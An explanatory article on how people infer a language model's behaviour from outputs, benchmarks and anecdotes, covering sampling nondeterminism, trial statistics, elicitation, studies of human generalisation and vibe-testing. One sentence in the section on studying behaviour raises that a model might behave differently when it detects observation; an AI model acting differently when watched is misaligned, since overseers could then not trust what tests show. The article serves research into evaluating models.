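# How people work out what a language model will do from its outputs, benchmarks and anecdotes

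## What can be learned about a language model from outside

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. Its developer trains it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large collection of writing well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. No one writes out their behaviour in advance, as a programmer writes the rules of a tax calculator, so people have to find out what a model will do with a particular request.

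People learn what a language model will do mostly by using it, but they also look up test scores and hear from colleagues about what went wrong. They might conclude that a model is good at Python, invents references and gives way when contradicted. Such an account is a behavioural model, a simplified description of the language model whose predictions can be wrong. People who form these accounts usually have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the weights produce on a given input. Developers have white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Developers also hold records that users do not normally see, including the training data, the traffic logs and the history of which version ran on which day.

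An outside observer can go wrong at the very start, by mistaking what produced the answer on the screen.

### What stands between the user and the weights

For any input, a language model computes a score for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A second program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If token i has score z_i, the chance of drawing it is proportional to e^(z_i/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. When two tokens' scores differ by 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at 0.5, and 1.6 to 1 at 2. An answer is therefore one draw from a huge number of possible answers, and an unlikely word near the beginning can change the text that follows.

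At temperature 0 the program always picks the top-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer, but on public services it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes this to changes in server load. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is, and the software may split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one comes first. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, by msuiche, cites Thinking Machines' finding that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen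 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

The user's message is also rarely the whole input. The operator of a service usually puts instructions before it, called the system prompt, which may set a tone, rule out subjects or ask for brevity. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies tools such as web search and determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, by the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), treats all of these and the prompt's wording as parts of an environment that an investigator has to vary before drawing conclusions about a model.

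Many services have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates for itself before it answers. This text can change the answer, because a problem too long to solve in one pass through the network may be solvable in several. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) recounts that researchers raised mathematics scores just by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, some time before developers trained models to work this way. Answers can also depend on which server handles the request. A large service spreads requests over many servers, and a fault in some of them affects only the answers those servers produce, as some users of Claude found in 2025.

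An early test of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, illustrates how much a harness can affect a model's answers. Few people had direct access to the model, so the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis put their questions to it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. According to the essayist Gwern, who published notes on GPT-3 from June 2020 onwards, the game passed on only about the last 1,000 tokens of text, blocked certain tokens, used a version of the model fine-tuned on adventure stories, and answered the first turn of any custom prompt with the older and much weaker GPT-2. Gwern reports that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

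Half is a large share, but it may overstate the game's effect. Summers-Stay retested only the failures, and because sampling is random, some would succeed on a second try even if the system were unchanged. Retesting the questions that AI Dungeon got right would have shown how many answers changed from right to wrong.

A chat service might get one multiplication wrong for several reasons. The model may have given the right product a 90% chance, and a wrong one happened to be sampled. The system prompt may demand an instant reply, the harness may have cut off part of the question, the effort setting may be at its lowest, or the request may have reached a faulty server. The weights may also hold no reliable method for multiplying numbers of that length. A screenshot looks the same in every case. Asking again will expose an unlucky sample, and raising the effort is easy where the service allows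 it. A request through the developer's programming interface (API) avoids the chat product's system prompt and harness. A faulty server is harder to rule out, because the user doesn't choose the server and normally can't tell which one replied.

### Three claims of rising difficulty

Suppose a user notices that a model, when she asks it to copy out a long list, leaves items out. She can make three claims about this:

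1. The pattern exists: the model really does drop items from long lists, more often than from short ones.
2. The pattern predicts new cases: next week's list of medicines will lose items too.
3. The pattern has a particular cause: the model loses track of long inputs.

The evidence that an item is missing is quite different from the evidence for why it is missing, but people easily infer the cause from a single missing item.

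To find out whether the pattern exists, she needs repeated trials under fixed conditions. She should decide beforehand how many trials to run and what counts as a dropped item, count every result, and run short lists for comparison. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, concludes that a single screenshot of ChatGPT can be informative but will almost never settle a hypothesis, unless the hypothesis is extremely narrow. He suspects a deeper problem, that people seldom spell out their hypothesis in enough detail to know what would count against it. Anecdotes, which are reports of one or a few interactions collected without a plan, are also selected before they reach the reader. A participant in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people like to share good samples and that critics like to share bad ones even more.

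Prediction asks for new cases. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, give this idea an exact form. They treat a model as a function M that takes an input X and some randomness R and returns an output. A behaviour is a simpler function B that takes the same input and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. The value of B is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the output:

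I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose the feature of interest is whether the copied list is incomplete, which happens half the time. Without a rule, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Now suppose the rule "it drops something if the list has more than forty items" is right nine times in ten, whether it predicts an incomplete copy or a complete one. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the rule supplies 0.53 bits. On a different mix of lists, where half the copies are still incomplete but the rule is right only six times in ten, it supplies 0.03 bits.

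A rule is useful only over some range of inputs, so the new cases used to test it must come from the range that the claim covers. Holtzman and colleagues also want the rule to be short. For a model without randomness, the perfect predictor is the model itself, which explains nothing, so they propose choosing the rule that minimises its length plus a weight times the uncertainty it leaves. A user wants much the same from her own picture of how the model behaves. It should be simple enough to remember and still predict most of what she will see.

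A pattern can be real and still not extend to other models or similar tasks. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used an automatic search to find prompts that improved models' scientific reasoning, and found that the gains often depended on heuristics that were specific to one model and did not carry over to others. Holtzman and Tan argue that claims of new abilities also often fail when someone tries a similar task. For example, a model that adds one-digit numbers may not add three-digit ones.

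To find the cause of a pattern, an observer has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the pattern changes. She also has to consider other explanations. If a model leaves out items from a long list, the cause might be the length of the input, but it might equally be a system prompt that asks for short answers or a cap on the length of the output. Asking the model to return only the last item of a long list would separate the first explanation from the other two, because the input would still be long but the answer would be short.

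A model's answers can vary at temperature 0 because traffic changes the size of the batch the server processes, which changes the computed numbers. Many engineers instead blamed the graphics processor, whose cores work at once and might add their results in whatever order they finish, changing how the sum is rounded. Thinking Machines tested this by running the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. When it changed the batch size, the numbers changed. Both tests are simple, but they need control of the hardware. A customer sending questions to a commercial service could have confirmed for years that the answers varied without learning that traffic was the cause.

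### How much a few trials show

If a model leaves an item off a list in k of n trials, the estimated rate of omission is p = k/n. The standard error of that estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 7 of 10 lists are incomplete, the estimate is 70% with a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either way, is 41% to 99%, though it is only approximate with so few trials. If 70 of 100 lists are incomplete, the interval is 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many trials. A comparison between two samples, such as one behind a claim that a model has got worse, is subject to the error in both.

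The formula breaks down after a clean run. With no failures p is 0 and so is the standard error, as if the matter were certain. The better approach is to find the failure rates that could still have produced such a run. If the true rate is q, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This q is an upper bound at 95% confidence.

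Suppose the user now tries a new version of the model on thirty long lists and it copies every one correctly. The approximation gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. A model that miscopies nearly one list in ten would pass this trial one time in twenty. A model that miscopies one in twenty would pass it 21% of the time, so thirty clean runs are very weak evidence against that error rate. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Thirty may be enough for someone drafting emails, but not for someone about to let the model copy prescriptions unattended.

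All of this assumes independent trials from the right range of inputs. Thirty runs on the same list count as only one trial of how the model handles lists in general. At temperature 0, they may amount to little more than one trial even of that list, because the runs can be near copies of each other. The discussion of GPT-3 mentioned earlier describes some prompts where the top-scoring token leads to a wrong answer. The model gives that answer every time at temperature 0, but sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Getting the same mistake ten times on such a prompt is a result of the temperature setting and doesn't show that the model is unable to answer correctly.

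How much an anecdote shows about a model also depends on how many other people were using it. If a thousand users each ask three questions of a model that errs 10% of the time, the chance that a given user sees three errors in a row is one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. That user has an honest and alarming story to post, while the others have little to report.

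### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

Rates describe what a model does with a certain kind of prompt, but people often want to know whether it can do a task at all. A success is stronger evidence on this question than a failure. Gwern put it in a heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". If GPT-3 answers a hard question correctly, and luck is an unlikely explanation, it must have the ability. If it fails, the prompt may have been unclear, the examples too few or the sampling settings wrong. Sabeti stated the same rule in a July 2020 post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, and illustrated it with story openings from four slightly different prompts, each run five times. Finding the input or setting that brings out an ability is called elicitation.

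Several early GPT-3 results, most of them collected by Gwern, show that a low score may not mark the limit of what a model can do, because a better prompt can raise it without any change to the weights. On a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but better prompting took it above 70%. In translation from French, OpenAI's prompt with ten worked examples did worse than a bare line marked "French:" followed by one marked "English:", apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue.

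Applied strictly, though, the rule means that no one can ever establish that a model is unable to do a task, since there is always another prompt to try. Gwern applies it more moderately. He considers that the model may be unable to do the task only after checking for too little context, a bad prompt, an encoding of words into tokens that hides their spelling or digits, and noisy sampling. In a test of parity (whether a string holds an odd or an even number of ones), he also looked at the probabilities behind the answers and found them split almost exactly evenly between 0 and 1, however many examples he supplied. Such a persistent even split suggests that the model had no ability to elicit, at least in this format, whereas a wrong answer with the right one close behind suggests poor elicitation.

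Successes can mislead too. Readers may not know how many attempts were needed to get one. Gwern estimated that he read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth showing, and about five by GPT-3. A reader who sees one good poem from each learns that both can write one, but not how much more often GPT-3 does, which a user would notice. A success may also have a simpler explanation than the ability it seems to show. Someone had written a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsensical questions, which suggested that it could tell sense from nonsense. Davis, the critic who had used AI Dungeon, added the option "I don't know" to the prompt and tried more questions. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions too, and "I don't know" to several easy ones. So although GPT-3 did reject nonsensical questions, this was weak evidence that it could tell them from sensible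 ones.

How much effort to put into elicitation depends on what is being forecast. A person who wants to know what her colleagues will get from a model should test it with the prompts they write, including the clumsy ones, and count the failures that poor prompts cause. If she instead wants to know what a determined and skilful user could extract, she should keep trying other approaches and treat her own failures as weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

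### The case for studying behaviour, and the trouble with causes

Trott explains why studying a model from outside is still necessary when its weights are available. One can use the weights to compute exactly how a model will complete "I like my coffee with cream and", but the computation covers only that input, and an explanation has to compress many cases into a general rule. Holtzman and colleagues call models complex systems and compare them to water, since even a good understanding of a single water molecule doesn't readily explain waves. They argue that researchers need to establish what a model does before asking why. Their main example is copying. Researchers first noticed that models of the current type reproduce unfamiliar names from earlier in a text, then found the internal components that do the copying. This led them to related components that seem to underlie a model's ability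 to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience. Some fish use an electric field to find objects in the dark, and shift their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and found that prey produce small local disturbances, while the broad signals mostly come from other fish communicating. This knowledge of the fish's behavior led them to test local signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

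Language models are in some ways easier to study than animals, because an investigator can take the exact conversation in which something odd happened, change one word and run it again as often as she likes. Holtzman and Tan build their defence of prompting on this. They separate exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary the prompt in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis, and they insist that both differ from adjusting a prompt until a score goes up. They also claim that language models don't suffer from observer effects, which is too strong. Friedman and Duede note that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, and an investigator who ignores this possibility may learn only how the model behaves in tests. Replaying a conversation also requires the same model, and Holtzman and colleagues themselves complain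 that commercial models change from day to day and that companies frequently retire them. Trott reports the related worry that knowledge of one model may be obsolete when the next appears.

The more serious objection is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Holtzman and colleagues concede that data on a bicycle's performance will not reveal its gears. They mention a well-known benchmark in which a system must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Systems could solve it from the second sentence alone, so a good score was no evidence that a system had compared the two. The remedy was another behavioural test, which was to withhold the first sentence and see what happened to the score. Much of the progress in finding causes from outside comes from thinking of a rival mechanism, finding an input on which the two mechanisms would produce different outputs, and trying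 it.

Researchers who look inside a model face the same difficulty. Friedman and Duede discuss probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect, for instance, whether the model represents a sentence as true. A successful probe might be tracking truth or what experts widely believe, because the two labels agree on nearly every sentence in the training set. It is also hard to use a probe to distinguish belief from acceptance, which means acting on a claim for present purposes without believing it. Philosophers separate the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance shifts with the practical stakes while belief shifts with the evidence. This is an experiment on behaviour, so one can run it through a chat window.

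Users can't always distinguish rival explanations by testing the model. For example, two explanations for why a model drops items from a list may differ only in what the training data contained, or in whether the omissions began with a change to the server software. If both predict the same output for every list a user could submit, only the developer's records can show which is correct.

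## How people generalise from one answer to the next

A user who has watched a model solve one problem can't test it on all the others, so she generalises from what she has seen, much as she would with a new colleague. A colleague who can do college physics can probably do school arithmetic, but may know nothing about Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such guesses about language models and asked whether the guesses lead them to use models for the right questions.

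b(x|f) is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees how the model answered another question, x′, their belief becomes b(x|x′, f), which is called the human generalization function. If someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers their estimate to 40%, the function's value for that pair of questions is 0.4.

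### Why a better model can score lower

Researchers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer to x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p(x) be the share of the set that x makes up. The model's performance is then

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

In everyday use, people decide which questions to hand over, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of x among the questions that people give to model f:

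Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Suppose model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. On a fixed test with equal numbers of all three kinds, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. If people choose which questions to ask, A's user works out that it can only do arithmetic and asks it only arithmetic questions, so A scores 1. B's user sees it answer multivariable calculus questions, assumes it can do any mathematics, and asks it all three kinds equally often. B still scores 2/3, which is now lower than A's score, although B can answer every question that A can.

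Vafa and colleagues prove that the ranking can flip in this way for any two models if the better one correctly answers every question the weaker one does, provided that the better model fails some question and the weaker one gets some question right. If people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. The proof allows for the worst possible choice of questions, so it doesn't show how often the ranking flips in practice.

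The share of correct answers also leaves out how much work a model did. With 100 questions of each kind, A's user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B's user gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, A is worth 100 to its user and B is worth 200 − 100c. B is the worse choice only if c is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is likely for medical advice but unlikely for suggested talk titles.

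### What people inferred from one answer

The survey took place on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had responded to a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

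In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates didn't change. To avoid collecting too many such pairs, the researchers used a bandit procedure, which puts most of its trials into options that look promising but keeps trying others. After each of seven rounds, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next round's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. This produced 18,480 judgements. For a test set, they had at least eight people judge each of 492 further pairs and kept the majority response, which brought the total to 18,972. Beliefs changed in 43% of the test pairs.

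These changes were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. BERT reached an AUC of 0.81, which means that if one pair changed beliefs and another didn't, it ranked the first one higher 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A simple rule that used only whether the model's first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. Larger language models did worse than BERT. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters reached 0.79 after training on the same data, and GPT-4 reached 0.64 with only ten examples in its prompt. But the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of predictions by the bandit, which was also a BERT model, so the test left out the pairs that would have been hardest for BERT to predict.

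Failures changed people's beliefs more than successes did. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance that people would change their beliefs averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely raise people's confidence about advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer would lower it. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Generalising like this is sensible with a person but can mislead with a model. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second.

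A small side experiment compared predictions about models with predictions about people, using chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. Their confidence matched the humans' accuracy better than the models'. Because they didn't know who had answered, their attitudes to AI can't easily explain the difference. Success on one question was apparently a better guide to the next answer when a person had answered than when a model had.

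### What happens when mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs fitted their answers. A question that the model gets right earns b, the belief that it would get it right. A question that it gets wrong earns α(1 − b), where α is the cost of a mistake relative to the value of a right answer. They divide the total by its maximum, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Someone with these costs should trust the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Three of the eight models scored as follows:

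| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

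This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions the model got wrong, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. That confidence works out at an average of a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4. A cautious user would want to know how many wrong answers each model gives on the questions that pass her threshold, which the score doesn't measure. The two models' scores also differ by only 0.013, based on 500 random pairs of questions, and the paper gives no margin of error.

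The researchers used BERT to estimate people's beliefs about GPT-4, which no one in the survey had stated. The estimates were based on the two questions and whether the model had answered the first one correctly. A model that gets more first answers right therefore receives higher estimated confidence in general, including on questions it will fail. This could happen with real users too, but they also know the product's name and reputation, see more than one answer and check some of them. Real users choose tools for their own work, whereas the participants were crowd workers earning $2.50 for about twelve minutes. The researchers acknowledge that they studied inferences from single answers, averaged over people, and that these inferences may change as people get to know the technology.

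The models are also old. Newer ones get far fewer of these benchmark questions wrong, so people have fewer chances to trust them wrongly on those questions. But people also give newer models harder tasks. The example of models A and B doesn't depend on any of this, but the scores in the table do.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge what an AI can do because they assume tasks that are hard for humans will also be hard for it. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, and its accuracy was unrelated to how many people failed a question. Participants nevertheless expected it to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy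 question than when it failed a hard one.

People seem to assume that a language model will choose as a person would. In the laboratory experiment *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone with this expectation would trust a model with single-variable calculus because it had done well at a different task.

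It is less clear that surprising failures put people off using a model. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in ten diagrams, either on the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Easy errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did. So people may draw the inference that Dreyfuss and Raux describe without acting on it much, at least when they have seen ten results from the same kind of task they are bidding on.

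How difficult people find a question is sometimes a good guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. But in mathematics and programming, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal activations to predict their success, and found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge to be difficult. A user can't know in advance which of these findings will hold for her own task.

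A model's success at one task doesn't reliably predict its success at a closely related one. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models predicted different facts from the same dataset, and their accuracy varied widely from one fact to another. A model that predicts several columns of a survey well may still fail on the column someone needs, so they have to test it on that column.

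### Whether practice and feedback help

Practice helps when people find out which answers were right, though they learn slowly. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or to an AI, and showed them the result each time. The questions were marked as belonging to one of two sets. The AI got 66% right on both, while humans got 78% on one and 23% on the other, so the best policy was to give the first set to the human and the second to the AI. After the 60 decisions, 55% of participants chose this policy when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 73% when the experimenters described it as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but many people in both groups still didn't choose the best policy.

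Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured the speed of learning. Their 240 participants worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with scripted AI answers that were right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. After every trial they saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require:

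change = (result − current belief)/(n₀ + t)

After each answer, a person's belief that the model will answer correctly should change by (result − current belief)/(n₀ + t). The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the number of observations the person's starting belief is worth. For example, if someone starts at 70% with n₀ equal to 10 and the first answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 0.7/11, or 6.4 percentage points. Participants typically changed their beliefs by about half as much as the formula required.

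Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task 10 points more optimistic about the AI began the next about 3 points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because the tasks are unrelated, but participants could not have known that the accuracy levels were set separately. With a real model, it can be reasonable to let performance on one task slightly influence expectations for another.

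Without feedback, people may learn nothing about a model's reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't, they followed the always-wrong model 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference. People often get these questions wrong, and the researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, so ordinary mistakes might be easier to spot. But people often ask a model because they don't know the answer, and then they have no feedback either.

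Longer conversations don't necessarily make up for this. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants read a chatbot's system prompt and predicted how it would score on several measures of behaviour. Their predictions were poor, and got slightly worse after a ten-minute conversation with it. The predictions improved when participants could see a display based on the model's activations, but producing such a display requires access to the model's internals.

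Telling people how accurate an AI is may not change how much they follow its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), this information brought some of the participants' beliefs about accuracy closer to the truth, but those who received it moved towards the AI's recommendations about as much as those who didn't.

### Whether the model's own confidence helps

A user might ask the model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models state is largely unrelated to whether they are right, and that they state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. Asking before the model starts work is also unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve, although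 the overestimate shrank in successive Claude models.

A model's explanation of its answer can raise users' confidence in their predictions more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy changed by −2 to +6 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

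A record of a model's past answers is a better guide to whether it will be correct than asking the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained language models to predict whether an answer would be correct, using records of which earlier answers were correct. On average, the best predictor's probabilities were within about 2 percentage points of the actual success rates. Models had little advantage in predicting their own correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B would be right better than Llama3-70B did. A user can keep a much smaller record, with a separate count for each kind of task, but she needs some way to check the answers.

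## Judging a model by using it: users' own tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

To find out whether a new model suits their work, users usually give it some of that work and read its output. This is vibe-testing, which means judging a model informally with one's own prompts and criteria. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and then tried to reproduce it experimentally. Software companies also vibe-test models before releasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some of its own testers had doubts about.

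### How people test models for themselves

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through X and Reddit. Almost all had a technical background, about half called themselves AI experts, and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested a model. The share among ordinary users is probably lower, since people who volunteer for a survey on vibe-testing are likely to be interested in it.

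Most respondents tried tasks from their own work and compared the answers of different models. When asked what mattered most in an answer, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. About half made up their prompts on the spot. Only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed, so the rest could easily mistake one unusually bad answer for the model's typical behavior.

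Among those who answered the question, 86% had met a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, a figure consistent with 38 of 44 people. But the question was whether this had ever happened, and someone who uses models daily has had many chances to see it. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how closely their impressions matched published scores, half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. So impressions and scores seem to agree fairly well for many of these people, with some exceptions. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, because benchmarks have faults too.

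The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half of them from YouTube and the rest from Reddit, blogs and news sites. They searched for models' names together with words such as "feels" and "vibes", so the collection can show how people vibe-test but not how often. Two language models picked out the individual tests, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. (They had chosen those two models by vibe-testing them.)

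They derived a two-part definition from the survey and the comparisons, in which the person adapts both the test and the criteria for judging the answer to herself. Someone who asks two models to explain a technical idea through cooking has chosen the subject, the audience and the difficulty. She then decides whether an answer is clear, too formal or tiring to read. Two people can disagree about a model without either being mistaken, because they gave it different tasks or wanted different things from it.

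An earlier project, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), measured impressions across users in general. It defined a vibe as any scale on which people can see two texts differ, such as from formal to friendly. GPT-4o read pairs of answers from models A and B and proposed such scales. Two other models then scored each pair 1 if A's answer was higher on the scale, −1 if it was lower and 0 if they did not differ. The average score shows how consistently the scale separates A from B. If A is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100 and B in 20, the average is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

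On real conversations that compared Llama-3-70b with its rivals, VibeCheck's scales identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time. They predicted which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. VibeCheck also found most of the differences that 200 people had listed in an earlier study comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones, but missed their observation that ChatGPT may invent facts. Readers can see a friendly tone in the text, but they have to check a fact to find out that it was invented.

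### An automatic vibe-test

Itzhak and colleagues wanted to know whether personal prompts and personal criteria really change which model wins. They built an automatic vibe-test out of short programming problems from two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. It works as follows:

1. A profile describes how a user writes requests and what she values in an answer, with weights from 1 to 5. A language model can produce one from a short description, but for the main experiment the researchers wrote four themselves: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer.
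2. A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main experiment, rewrites each problem as that user might put it. The instructions forbid it to change the task.
3. Two competing models answer the original problem, the personalised version and a control version, which changes the wording but adds nothing about the user.
4. The benchmark's own tests check whether each program works. If only one does, the model that wrote it wins.
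5. Otherwise, language models judge the two answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, including clarity and fit with her workflow. They see each pair in both orders, in case they favour whichever answer comes first, and the weights in the profile decide the winner.

One original problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In GPT-5.1's version for the beginner, the code should be plain and run in a notebook, and the answer should include a short explanation before each block, a recap, a link to classroom statistics and a few small experiments to try.

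The most striking results came from a contest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that OpenAI also made. GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons on MBPP+:

| Profile | Original prompts | Control prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

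Both parts of the definition affect the result. The original prompts are the same for all four profiles, so only the criteria can explain why GPT-5.1 wins 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. With the beginner's criteria held fixed, changing the prompts raises GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 77%. The control prompts show that rewording alone has little effect.

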